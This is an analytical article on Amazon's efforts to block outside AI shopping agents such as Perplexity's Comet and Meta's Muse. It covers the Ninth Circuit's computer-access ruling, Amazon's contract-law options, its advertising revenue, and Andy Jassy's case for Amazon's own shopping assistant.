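On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously lifted the injunction. They decided that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion.

The reasoning depends on how Comet works. Comet is a browser that runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find headphones on Amazon, the browser requests the page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the user's computer to carry out. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

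Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, begins with the wording of the anti-hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. That means a person or a company must do the accessing. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", so the question was whether Perplexity had used it to access Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering the computer system itself, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not meet that definition.

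Courts had reached opposite results in two earlier cases. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under the same law. The company, which combined people's social media contacts on a single page, kept causing messages to be sent inside Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. In 2022 a district court found BrandTotal not liable for a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users. Unlike that extension, Comet's Assistant does more than record. But the judges in the Power Ventures case had assumed, without discussing it, that the company accessed Facebook's computers, so their decision did not settle that question.

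The judges also had reason to be cautious because this is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability. If Perplexity had broken it, customers who used Comet might have been guilty of helping. Smith thought Congress probably had not meant to expose people to prosecution for using a browser to shop.

The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had submitted statements that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, but Smith called the damage to the shopping experience "abstract" and questioned whether customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame it for that damage. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

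These findings bear on two of Amazon's complaints about Muse, lost personalization and security. They do not show that either complaint is wrong, because the evidence was about a different product and the judges were deciding only whether the harm justified a court order before trial. But to get a similar order against Meta, Amazon will need better evidence than it had against Perplexity.

In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. It called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September, two days after Muse's release and ten days before Amazon blocked it, the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

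### Why Muse could be treated differently

The Ninth Circuit's decision protects Perplexity better than it would protect Meta, because Muse does not run on the user's computer.

| | Comet's Assistant | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | On the user's own computer | On a virtual machine in Meta's cloud |
| Which computer requests pages from Amazon | The user's | Meta's |
| Where the login details are | In the user's browser | In secure storage on Meta's virtual machine |
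| What the company's servers do | Receive screenshots and return instructions | Run the agent and its browser |

The law firm Cooley draws the same distinction in general terms in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). It writes that agents that do not pass their requests through the user's computer "will pose greater risk" to the companies that make them. Cooley published this a month before Muse existed, but the description fits Muse well.

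Meta also refused Amazon's request to keep out, much as Power Ventures carried on after Facebook told it to stop. A court that followed the 2016 Power Ventures decision closely could conclude that Meta was accessing Amazon's computers without authorization.

Meta would have a reasonable defence. It gives each user a separate virtual machine, and Muse follows that user's instructions and checks with them before buying anything. Meta could argue that the customer is still the one shopping, on a computer in a data centre. It would be odd if a person committed no offence by using an agent on a laptop, but the company behind the agent broke a hacking law by running the same software in the cloud. The rule that ambiguities count against liability would also help Meta.

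Smith limited the decision to the facts in the Perplexity case and wrote that the judges were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It is therefore uncertain how a court would rule on Muse.

### The turn to contract law

On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. The complaint accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If that statement was about how Perplexity's servers communicate with Amazon's, the complaint disputes the fact on which the August decision rested, and Amazon could argue that Perplexity did access its computers.

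Constantin observes that the amended complaint and the block on Muse both rely on contract law rather than hacking law. The Ninth Circuit had pointed to this route in a footnote, where Smith wrote that the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service.

A contract claim avoids the question of who accesses a computer. Amazon's agent rules apply to anyone who uses an agent in the store or who allows, enables or causes its use. A customer who sends Muse to buy headphones breaks the rules, and Amazon evidently wrote them to cover the agent's maker too.

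A contract claim would be difficult because a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Customers accepted Amazon's conditions when they opened their accounts, but Meta can argue that Muse's users did the shopping and that it never agreed to those conditions itself. Amazon might answer that its conditions apply to everyone who uses its services, or that Meta is inducing customers to break their agreements, which can be a separate legal wrong. Amazon would also have to show what losses the breach caused, and the Ninth Circuit was unimpressed by its evidence of harm.

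Amazon could act against customers more easily, since the conditions let it close accounts at its "sole discretion". But it would lose shoppers by closing their accounts. The pop-up gives Amazon most of the benefit without losing the customer, who can dismiss the message and shop in the ordinary way.

### What a store can do without a court

Amazon lost in August, but the judges decided only that a court should not use the hacking laws to order Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon's store. They did not order Amazon to serve agents or remove technical barriers, so it remains free to detect and refuse agents, as it does with Muse.

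In *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advise retailers on this basis. They are lawyers at Ballard Spahr, a firm that represents stores. They recommend software that detects automated visitors, stronger login checks, limits on how quickly an account can make transactions, and terms that clearly prohibit agents. They also advise stores to record each block and any attempt to evade it, since these records could support a later claim.

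The Conditions of Use give Amazon the same power, allowing it to limit agents "by technical measures". Amazon can act faster this way than by suing. It stopped Muse in one evening, but ten months after suing Perplexity in November 2025, it still had no order in force.

Some parts of the August opinion favour agents. The judges thought an injunction would reduce consumers' choice and hold back a new technology. But they were weighing whether an injunction would serve the public interest, not whether a store has a duty to its visitors. They also did not consider whether competition law might limit what a company of Amazon's size can refuse.

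### Other companies' agents

Muse is one of many agents Amazon has tried to block. RetailWire reported in March that Amazon was blocking dozens of agents, including ChatGPT, and TechSpot reported in September that Amazon was working to keep out agents from Google and OpenAI.

Many of the earlier measures were much weaker than the one against Muse. In August 2025 Amazon added six AI crawlers to its robots.txt file, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically, and robots.txt is a public file in which a site's owner lists the programs that should stay away. One of the six crawlers was Meta's, so Amazon had told Meta to keep a crawler out of the store more than a year before Muse.

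In November 2025 Amazon added two OpenAI programs to its robots.txt file, where it asks certain programs not to access its site. One fetches live information when a ChatGPT user asks a question, and the other supports OpenAI's search engine. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that these entries are not legally binding, so a program can ignore them. The pop-up, by contrast, stops Muse even though Meta refused to cooperate.

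Most of these programs also had a different purpose from Muse's. A crawler that gathers product descriptions to train an AI model gives Amazon nothing, but Muse brings a customer who may want to buy. Amazon accepted that it might lose some sales by blocking Muse, and its advertising business gives it one reason to take that risk.

### The advertising at stake

Brands pay Amazon to show their products prominently in search results and on product pages. If a shopper searches for headphones and sees two sponsored pairs above the others, Amazon earns money from the advertisements and again from any sale. If Muse does the search, its software reads the page and reports the pairs that fit the request, so no person sees the advertisements on the page.

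Advertisers do not want to pay for visits by AI agents. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's argument that AI traffic forces the company to filter out fraudulent ad views before charging advertisers. Agents can therefore create extra work for Amazon even when they don't buy anything.

Amazon's advertising revenue was $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost a tenth of its net sales. That matters in a business with thin margins, because showing an advertisement costs far less than buying, storing and delivering a product. Some of the revenue comes from advertisements on Amazon's video service, which don't depend on people browsing the store.

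Perplexity, the defendant, argues that this is the real reason for the lawsuit. In a statement quoted by RetailWire, it said that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" in the store and cannot be persuaded to buy more. Perplexity has an interest in making this argument, but EMARKETER, a research firm with no part in the case, also thinks Amazon wants to control the shopping experience, including the advertisements people see. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell through AI, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

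Amazon's stated concern about stolen passwords may be sincere even if the company is also worried about its advertising revenue. But the security complaints alone don't explain why Amazon reserves the right to exclude an agent that identifies itself and follows every rule.

### Why advertising growth slowed

Amazon attributed the slower advertising growth of 11% to Prime Day's move from the third quarter to the second. The sale brings many shoppers, and brands spend heavily to reach them. Advertising revenue was indeed slightly higher in the second quarter, at $19.8 billion, than in the third.

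Prime Day's move probably explains part of the slowdown, but perhaps not all. If the move took four percentage points off advertising growth, as it did off total sales growth, advertising would otherwise have grown about 15%. Before the third-quarter results, EMARKETER forecast advertising revenue of $83.34 billion for 2026, about 23% more than the $68 billion TechSpot gives for 2025.

For Prime Day alone to explain the gap between 11% and 23%, the 2025 sale would have had to bring in about $1.7 billion of extra advertising revenue. Amazon earned an average of $192 million a day from advertising that quarter, so its daily advertising revenue would have had to more than triple over the four days of the sale. This is possible during Amazon's biggest sale, but it is a lot to attribute to one event. The sale's new date also doesn't easily explain why revenue was below analysts' forecasts, because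 they had known about the date for months.

The payment data support Jassy's statement that outside agents were not the cause. Agents spent $5 million a day through Stripe over the Black Friday weekend. If all of that money would otherwise have gone to Amazon, and each dollar had brought in 10 cents of advertising revenue, Amazon would have lost $500,000 a day. It earned $213 million a day from advertising in the third quarter. Agent spending at the Black Friday rate throughout that quarter would therefore have reduced advertising growth by about a quarter of a percentage point. Agents actually spent far less, because Muse appeared only three weeks before the quarter ended.

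It is harder to rule out an effect from people who do their research elsewhere but buy on Amazon, because the payment data don't show it. Someone who asks ChatGPT to recommend headphones and then opens that product on Amazon may see fewer advertisements than someone who starts with a search in the store. Adobe's figures are mildly reassuring for Amazon, since people who reach American stores from AI services view more pages than other visitors.

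Amazon's interest in blocking agents is therefore mostly about the future. Agents cost it almost nothing in 2026, but they would be harder to block once millions of customers were used to shopping through them.

### Advertisements inside Amazon's own assistant

Amazon does not face the same loss when customers talk to Alexa for Shopping, because it sells advertising there too, through sponsored prompts, which are advertisements that open a conversation with the assistant.

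A shopper comparing headphones for a long flight might see one brand's advertisement as a question about how well its headphones block engine noise. If the shopper taps it, the assistant answers with information about that product, and the shopper can then ask about battery life or a rival pair. The brand, which once paid for a place in a list, has now paid to influence what the conversation is about.

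If the same shopper asks Muse, the conversation happens in Meta's app, and Amazon has no prompt to sell. Amazon therefore has a reason to prefer its own assistant even if both agents would lead to the same purchase. Amazon does not report revenue from the prompts separately, so it isn't clear how much of its advertising revenue it would keep if conversations largely replaced searches.

Shoppers have reason to be careful with both companies. Amazon earns money from brands that want its assistant to discuss their products, which gives it a reason to favour them. Axios reported at the launch that Muse carried no advertising, but Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales. That fee would give Meta a similar reason to favour the stores that pay it.

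### Business partners in talks

Amazon and Meta are also business partners. In November 2023 they began letting Americans link their Facebook and Instagram accounts to Amazon and buy products from Amazon's ads without leaving Meta's apps. Amazon was willing to let people buy through Meta when Amazon had agreed to the terms, chose the products and handled the checkout, but Meta made those choices for Muse without Amazon's involvement.

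That history makes a deal plausible, and the two companies were in talks by late November. The terms of a deal would be evidence of why Amazon blocked Muse. If Meta mainly has to make Muse identify itself and stop storing Amazon passwords, Amazon's security complaints were probably important. If Amazon gets a fee, a share of advertising or control over which products Muse shows, its commercial motive probably mattered more.

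## Does the figure support Amazon's case for its own assistant?

If Amazon and Meta reach a deal, Alexa for Shopping will have to compete with Muse inside Amazon's store. Jassy told analysts on 29 October why he expects Amazon's assistant to stay ahead there. According to iProUP's *CEO de Amazon desestima a los agentes de compras con IA* (2026), an analyst had asked whether AI shopping agents were hurting Amazon's advertising business, and Jassy answered with a firm no. His reasons, together with his other remarks on the call, make an argument in four steps:

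1. Few customers do much shopping through outside agents yet.
2. The experience is "still not great, nor more convenient" than going to the retailer directly.
3. Amazon's assistant already has the customer's purchase history, shipping address and payment details.
4. Alexa for Shopping will therefore be "the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon", although Amazon also expects to work with horizontal agents.

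Jassy did not name Muse, so his argument applies to outside agents in general. His conclusion also covers only Amazon's store. He would still be right if someone used Muse at every other shop and Alexa for Shopping only at Amazon.

An assistant can be the "primary shopping agent" without being the main way people shop. Amazon's assistant would be the primary agent if it helped with four of every 100 Amazon orders, another agent helped with one, and the other 95 involved no agent.

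### How Jassy's position changed

A year earlier, on the results call of 30 October 2025, John Blackledge of the investment bank TD Cowen asked how Amazon would serve customers who send agents to buy things. Jassy said he expected "over time to partner with third-party agents", according to a transcript titled *2025 Q3 AMAZON*. He complained that these agents lacked personalization and shopping history, that their delivery estimates were "frequently wrong" and that their prices were "often wrong". Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner* (2025) pointed out that Amazon was then blocking agents from scraping its site. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

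Jassy discussed the subject again in February, in remarks covered by Retail Brew, and on 29 April 2026, in a call that MarketBeat published as *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

| Results call | Faults he found in outside agents | Working with them | Amazon's own assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No personalization or shopping history; wrong prices and delivery estimates | Expected to partner "over time" | Rufus was improving and more people were using it |
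| February 2026 | No shopping history; many wrong prices and product details | Open to a deal if the "value exchange" suited both sides | Shoppers would prefer a retailer's own agent |
| April 2026 | No personalization or shopping history; wrong prices and product details | In talks to improve the experience | Aimed to make Rufus "the best shopping assistant anywhere" |
| October 2026 | "Not great, nor more convenient" than going direct | Anticipates working with them | Will be the "primary shopping agent" for Amazon's store |

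Jassy has expected to work with outside agents throughout, but he has become more confident about Amazon's own assistant. In April he said it would be "interesting over time which agents customers choose to use". Six months later he predicted which ones they would choose in Amazon's store.

He also seems to have raised his standard for outside agents. Better software, or better data from Amazon, could correct a wrong price. It is harder for an agent to be more convenient than Amazon's own app, because it could get every price right and still take longer than one-click ordering.

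In October 2025 and April 2026, Jassy compared outside agents to early search engines. Search engines got better at sending shoppers to online stores, he said, but they never became a large source of Amazon's visits. The comparison supports his view that many people will keep going straight to Amazon. It fits less well once agents start buying, because an agent can visit the store in the customer's place, whereas a search engine sends the customer there to see Amazon's pages, prices and advertisements.

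### Does low use show that outside agents are weak?

Jassy was right that few people shop through agents. Over the Black Friday weekend, a month after the call, agents accounted for about 0.03% of Americans' online spending. He had made a similar point in 2025, when he said search engines supplied a very small part of Amazon's referral traffic, and outside agents a very small part of that.

The obvious objection is that Amazon cites how few customers use outside agents while blocking most of those agents. Digital Commerce 360 ranks Amazon first among North American online retailers by sales but only 158th in its AI Commerce Rankings, which it compiles with the company ReFiBuy. Amazon's blocks probably contribute to the lower ranking.

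However, the blocks can't directly explain much of the low use, because agents are rare even in stores that allow them. Suppose Amazon took half of all American online spending and agents could buy nothing there. Their share of the other half would then be 0.06%, compared with 0.03% of all online spending.

The blocks may also have an indirect effect that this calculation leaves out. Someone who asks Muse to reorder coffee filters from Amazon and gets a pop-up may stop asking Muse to shop anywhere, because an agent is less useful if its user has to remember which stores accept it. The effect could reduce use by much more than half, though it is unlikely to be the main reason agents have such a tiny share.

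A simpler explanation is that the products are new. Jassy spoke 51 days after Muse's release, and agent orders grew quickly that autumn. In April, discussing Amazon's own plans for AI, he said some new experiences "may take a while for customers to get used to". The same allowance should apply to outside agents. Low use in October 2026 is good evidence that outside agents had not yet changed how people shop, but weak evidence about how they will shop in two years.

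The figure does support Jassy's answer about advertising, as the payment data showed. He expects advertising revenue to grow by a high-teens percentage in the holiday quarter, according to Constantin. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*, notes that this would be slower than the 22% growth a year earlier.

### How good is the experience?

Jassy's claim about quality is harder to check. In October 2025 and April 2026 he said outside agents often got prices wrong, but he did not name the agents or give an error rate. He gave no error rate for Rufus either, so his remarks can't show whether Rufus is more accurate.

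Some of the errors Jassy described could result from Amazon's own blocks. Amazon's prices change often enough for Auto Buy to check them every 30 minutes. A chatbot that cannot open the product page has to rely on an older copy, another website or its training data. If headphones cost $149 last week and $129 today, a chatbot using last week's copy will give the wrong price however capable its model is. In November 2025, Amazon asked OpenAI's program for fetching live information to stay out of its store, so ChatGPT had less access to current prices when Jassy repeated his complaint about them in April 2026.

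Amazon can fairly reply that Jassy first complained about wrong prices in October 2025, before the company excluded that program. But Amazon had already added other companies' crawlers to its list that summer, and a complaint about chatbots in 2025 is weak evidence about Muse.

Muse opens the store's live page and can read the same price a person would see. Delivery estimates depend on the customer's address, and Muse could get the right one if it were signed in to the customer's account. It can still make other mistakes, such as choosing the wrong size or overlooking a seller's high delivery charge. But the errors Jassy listed in 2025 are mostly made by software that answers without visiting the store.

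An agent that does visit the store has a different weakness, because it has to get a series of steps right. To buy headphones, it must understand the request, find suitable products, pick the right model, read the price and delivery terms, fill the cart and complete the checkout. If it gets each of the six steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes about 74% of orders correctly (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). At 99% per step, it completes about 94% correctly.

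These success rates are invented, but they show how an agent that seems competent at every step can still be frustrating to use. The experience could also improve quickly, because in this example a gain of four percentage points per step cuts failures from 26 in 100 orders to six. Jassy's "still not great" may therefore have been accurate in October but out of date a few months later.

### When going direct is more convenient

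Jassy compared outside agents with going to a retailer "to research or one-click order there". Research and one-click ordering are very different tasks. For a repeat order of dishwasher tablets, one-click ordering is probably quicker than using an agent. The customer opens the app, finds the last order and taps a button, which may take 15 seconds. With an agent, the customer has to type a request, wait while the software works through the store's pages and then approve the purchase.

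Research often takes longer, and an agent can save the customer more time. Someone who wants headphones for a long flight might spend four minutes in each of five stores, or 20 minutes. Even an agent that took longer than that could be more convenient, because the customer might spend only two minutes on the request and the results and could do something else in between.

Jassy made a similar distinction in 2025. He said few experiences were better than coming to Amazon "if you know what you want to buy", but that a shopper who doesn't know may still be better served by a salesperson in a physical store. He expected AI to make online shopping better than physical stores for those shoppers. This is a good argument for shopping assistants, but it applies to Muse as much as to Amazon's own assistant.

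Repeat use gives some indirect evidence about an agent's quality, because fewer people would come back if the experience were consistently bad. Most of the people in Stripe's data who bought through an agent over the Black Friday weekend had done so before, and new Muse users were more likely to stay in December than in September.

However, neither finding measures how well agents shop. People may keep Muse for its help with email and never buy anything with it. Stripe's finding covers only people who bought something that weekend, so it leaves out anyone who gave up after one disappointing purchase in September.

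Amazon could also argue that a store needs shopping agents to meet a higher standard than early users do. An early user may forgive an agent that orders the wrong charger, but Amazon still has to process and pay for the return. The customer may also blame the store, although the Ninth Circuit doubted this in the Perplexity case.

### What Amazon knows about its customers

Jassy's strongest argument is based on what Amazon already knows about its customers. On the October call he described an assistant "constantly by your side as you browse" that customers can ask to buy something based on earlier purchases, without entering an address or card number. He called this "uniquely helpful and convenient".

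Already having the customer's address and card gives Amazon a small advantage. A Muse user has to provide them only once, so after the first order, buying through Muse takes no more typing than buying through Amazon.

Purchase history matters more. If a customer asks for "the same printer ink as last time", an assistant needs to see the last order to get it right without asking. But Muse could read the customer's past orders too if Amazon let it sign in to the account. Amazon objects to that, so when Jassy says that outside agents lack a customer's history, he is partly describing a result of Amazon's own rules rather than a lack of ability in the agents. Amazon may have good privacy reasons for those rules.

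In April, Jassy mentioned knowing what "other customers like you are buying", which no agent can learn by signing in to one account. Amazon can use millions of orders and returns to answer one customer's question. It can see, for example, whether people who bought a certain pair of headphones often returned them within a week and kept a different pair. PYMNTS, writing about that call, also suggested that customer data could be the core of Amazon's strategy.

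Muse has information that Amazon usually lacks. The user's calendar and email may show that their flight leaves on Thursday, that they bought a new phone from another store last month, or that their old headphones are still under warranty. These details may help Muse work out why the person is shopping today, although Amazon's assistant has more data about products and about its customers as a group. Which information matters more depends on the purchase. Amazon has the advantage for printer ink, but Muse may have it for a present for a friend whose tastes come up in the user's emails.

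Jassy also assumes that the customer has already chosen a store. In April he said that people who like a particular retailer would often start with its assistant "because it's where you're doing your shopping". That is plausible for people who open Amazon's app by habit, but it doesn't apply to someone who asks Muse for headphones before deciding where to buy them. That person may never open Amazon's app and see its assistant, however much information it has. The larger risk to Amazon is that more purchases begin this way. The 400 million figure cannot measure that risk, because it counts only people who came to Amazon.

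### An assistant in the search bar

Amazon put its assistant in the main search bar of its own store, so customers often encounter it without choosing to. The number of users would be good evidence of preference if customers had instead picked it from several equally accessible assistants.

Sending even a small share of searches to the assistant by default can produce a very large annual user count. If 500 million people each typed 50 searches into Amazon's store in a year, and the software sent 3.2% of searches to the assistant at random, the chance that a given person never used it would be 0.968⁵⁰, or about 20%. The other 80%, about 400 million people, would have used it at least once without choosing to.

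In practice, the software looks for questions rather than choosing searches at random. People who ask one question probably ask several, so Amazon would have to send a larger share of searches to the assistant to reach the same number of people. Many customers also open the chat window deliberately. But the example shows that the assistant could reach 400 million users in a year with very little active choice by customers.

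Amazon has two good replies. The first is that a default gives people a chance to use a product but cannot make them like it. Microsoft includes its Edge browser with Windows, and many people use it mainly to download Chrome. Amazon's customers could likewise scroll past the assistant's answers and go on searching as before, but interactions per active user have more than doubled in a year. Some of that increase comes from the search bar passing more questions to the assistant, so it is weaker evidence that customers like the assistant than it looks, but it gives no sign that they are turning away.

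The second reply is that a convenient location is itself a benefit. A shopper in a store aisle would rather ask the assistant there than phone an expert elsewhere, even if the expert knows more. Jassy's case depends heavily on this kind of convenience, and he doesn't need to show that customers would choose Alexa for Shopping if every agent were equally easy to reach.

Default placement therefore supports his forecast, though it makes the user count weaker evidence of quality. Amazon controls the search bar and can keep its assistant there as long as it likes, and most customers will probably keep using whatever answers them first. The 400 million users are good evidence that Amazon can put an assistant in front of a huge number of people, which matters a lot when forecasting which agent will be most common in Amazon's store.

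Amazon could measure preference directly by giving a random group of customers ordinary search results, with the assistant one tap away. If most of those who had been using the assistant still opened it, that would show they wanted it. A 90% fall in use would mean that most of the earlier use came from the assistant's position in the search bar. This experiment would compare the assistant only with ordinary search, and Amazon would have to give Muse access to its store to compare the two assistants.

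Jassy's forecast is unlikely to be wrong while the best-known rivals are shut out, because Alexa for Shopping would then be the primary agent in Amazon's store whether it had 400 million users or 4 million. The forecast will be tested only if Amazon works with outside agents, as Jassy has said it expects to, on terms that let them shop properly.

### Customers who want a choice

On the April call, Jassy gave a good argument for letting customers pick a shopping agent, although he was talking about AI models. An analyst had asked about OpenAI's models in Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud customers use models from several companies. Jassy answered that customers "want choice", that there is "not one tool to rule the world", and that each model is better than the others at some things. The same is probably true of shopping agents.

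Amazon earns money differently in its cloud business and its store. A cloud customer who switches models in Bedrock still pays Amazon, while a shopper who switches from Alexa for Shopping to Muse may buy the same headphones from Amazon but see none of its advertisements. Amazon therefore has less to lose from offering choice in its cloud business, which may explain why it offers more choice there than in its store.

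The main benefit of a horizontal agent is that it can compare shops. If a pair of headphones costs $150 at Amazon with free delivery and $135 at another store with $6 delivery, an agent that checks both saves the customer $9. Amazon's assistant can show a year of Amazon's own prices and some products from other merchants, but Amazon has little reason to have it point out that a competitor is cheaper, as an independent adviser routinely would.

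Muse is not fully independent either, because Meta plans to charge a fee on sales. It also cannot make a complete comparison while Amazon blocks it. If Amazon had the cheaper pair, Muse's user might pay more elsewhere without knowing it. The block therefore reduces the main advantage of a horizontal agent, but it also makes Amazon lose some sales it would have won on price.

In October 2025 Jassy seemed confident that Amazon would win such comparisons. He argued that people would buy from the company with the broadest selection, good value and fast, reliable delivery, whatever agent they used. If he is right, Amazon should want accurate agents to compare its offers with everyone else's. His complaint about wrong prices and delivery estimates then makes more sense, because an agent that lists Amazon's delivery time as five days instead of one will send the order to another store. But giving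 agents correct information would solve that problem better than keeping them out.

### Zuckerberg's answer and Bank of America's test

Zuckerberg has attributed some companies' reluctance to timing. Herrera quotes him as saying, "Obviously, not everyone wants to be an early adopter. That's fine." He added that Meta would work with companies on terms that made sense for them. He apparently said this the week before Amazon's call, so he was not replying to Jassy, and he doesn't name any company in the quotation.

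The term "early adopter" doesn't fit Amazon well. A late adopter waits until a new product is proven, but Amazon has offered an AI shopping assistant since February 2024, two and a half years before Muse appeared. Amazon is holding back from Meta's product while promoting its own. Zuckerberg's offer of flexible terms is more relevant, because a month later Amazon and Meta were discussing an end to the block.

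Some analysts see Muse as a test for Amazon. Constantin names Justin Post of Bank of America, who made the point in a research note the week of the results. Post had asked about Amazon's cloud business and AI models on the company's calls in October 2025 and April 2026. His note suggests that Muse had made shopping agents a more pressing question for investors.

The test could have different results for investors and customers. Jassy told analysts in October that Amazon's stores business has double-digit operating margins "inclusive of ads", and advertising probably supplies much of that profit. A customer might bring Amazon $100 of profit a year, $70 of it from advertising. If that customer sends Muse instead and sees no advertisements, Amazon keeps $30. If Amazon blocks Muse, it keeps the full $100 from every such customer who stays and nothing from those who leave.

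With these invented amounts, Amazon earns more by blocking Muse than by letting it in, unless more than 70% of the customers who want to use Muse leave Amazon altogether. Amazon could therefore lose half of those customers and still earn more by blocking it. Steady profits would reassure investors, but they wouldn't show that customers prefer Alexa for Shopping.

The calculation would change if Amazon could earn money from visits by agents. A fee from Meta of $40 per customer would raise the $30 to $70, and the block would then be profitable only if fewer than 30% of those customers left. Such a fee may be what Jassy meant by a suitable "value exchange". The possibility of one gives both companies a reason to negotiate while few people shop through agents and neither has much to lose.
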